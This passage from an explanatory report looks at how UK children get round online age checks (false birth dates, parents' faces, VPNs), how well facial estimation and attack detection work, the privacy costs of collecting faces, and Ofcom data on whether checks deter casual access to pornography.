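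The most common method, entering a false date of birth, works only where a site accepts the date a visitor enters, so it does not defeat any age estimator. Borrowed logins and devices also avoid the camera check. According to Internet Matters, 26% of parents had allowed their child to bypass a check, and the trade association adds that 17% had actively helped. If a parent shows their own face for a child, PAD correctly detects a live person and the estimator correctly classifies that person as an adult. Only a repeated check, or a link between the check and the person using the account, could detect the switch.

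VPNs have attracted more attention than these figures seem to justify. Ofcom estimates that daily VPN users in the UK rose from 1.2 million before the duties began to 2.2 million afterwards, but it cannot tell from its data how many are children. Biometric Update reports that the charity Childnet surveyed children and parents in November 2025 and concluded that children did not cause the increase. VPNs do work well for avoiding age checks. Of the 154 sites in the Milan study, only one appeared to block them, and two others required a check from every country tested.

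All of these surveys probably underestimate circumvention, because children may not want to admit it to a researcher. Their percentages also include children who never faced a check. In the Internet Matters survey, 53% said that a platform had recently asked them to verify their age. If about half of teenagers had faced a card, document or face check, the 5% who got around one would be roughly 10% of those who had faced one. Even so, the surveys are not evidence that most teenagers are defeating face scans. However, 46% of children told Internet Matters that age checks are easy to bypass and 17% said they are difficult, though "age checks" here includes date-of-birth boxes.

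### Whether the results justify collecting faces

Asking every visitor for a selfie is harder to justify if the check is easy to get past. *X-rated Compliance Theater* argues that the protection such a check provides may not justify the loss of privacy for adults. On a pornography site, someone could connect a person's face with their sexual interests.

The privacy risk depends on what happens to the picture. Two social media services told Ofcom that they process personal data for the check only on the user's device, while a provider for one pornography service keeps facial images and identity documents for up to an hour. Users can't easily verify such statements. In 2025, a breach at a contractor for the messaging platform Discord may have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users. Biometric Update points out that those documents came from appeals about age, not from the face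 check itself. However, most age checks include appeals and fallbacks.

The Milan researchers' preferred remedy is "double anonymity", in which the company that checks a visitor's age does not learn which site they want to enter, and the site does not learn who they are. In the UK, 40 of the 69 sites with age checks offered at least one option described this way, although outsiders usually could not confirm it. Double anonymity would make a leak less damaging, but it would not prevent someone from fooling the age check with a picture on a screen.

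Age checks may reduce casual access even if a determined teenager can beat them. Ofcom monitored the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14 for four weeks each, between October 2025 and March 2026. About 8% visited a pornography service, and half of those visited only services with age checks. Some 87% of all visits lasted less than 30 seconds, which suggests that many children left when they met a check. Five children had also visited pornography services in an earlier round of monitoring. Their visits to one large site fell from 122 to eight after it introduced age checks.

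Five children are far too few to measure an effect, and short visits are only indirect evidence. We also learn little about PAD from the children who left, because a child who gives up when asked for a selfie would do so however good the detector was. A weak check might therefore deter casual visitors almost as well as a strong one, at least until an easy way past it is widely known. The trade association told Ofcom that social media posts had already encouraged copycat attacks.

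Some children went to services without age checks. One 14-year-old boy visited 15 pornography services in a single session, leaving most of them quickly and staying longest on one with no age check. About 4% of the children reached services that displayed pornography without any check. Enforcement against those services would have helped these children more than better attack detection on other sites, which would have made no difference to them.

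On this evidence, the deterrent effect is plausible, and the privacy objection is strongest against services that collect faces without working PAD, because every adult loses some privacy for much less protection. The British government's planned ban on under-16s using certain social media services, which it expects to take effect in spring 2027, may change the balance. Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026), published in October, keeps facial age estimation among four methods the regulator considers highly effective at that age, alongside banking checks, digital identity and photo ID, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom recommends photo ID needed for social media age checks*. Teenagers can switch pornography sites more easily than they can replace a social network their friends use, so more of them may have a reason to attack the check itself.
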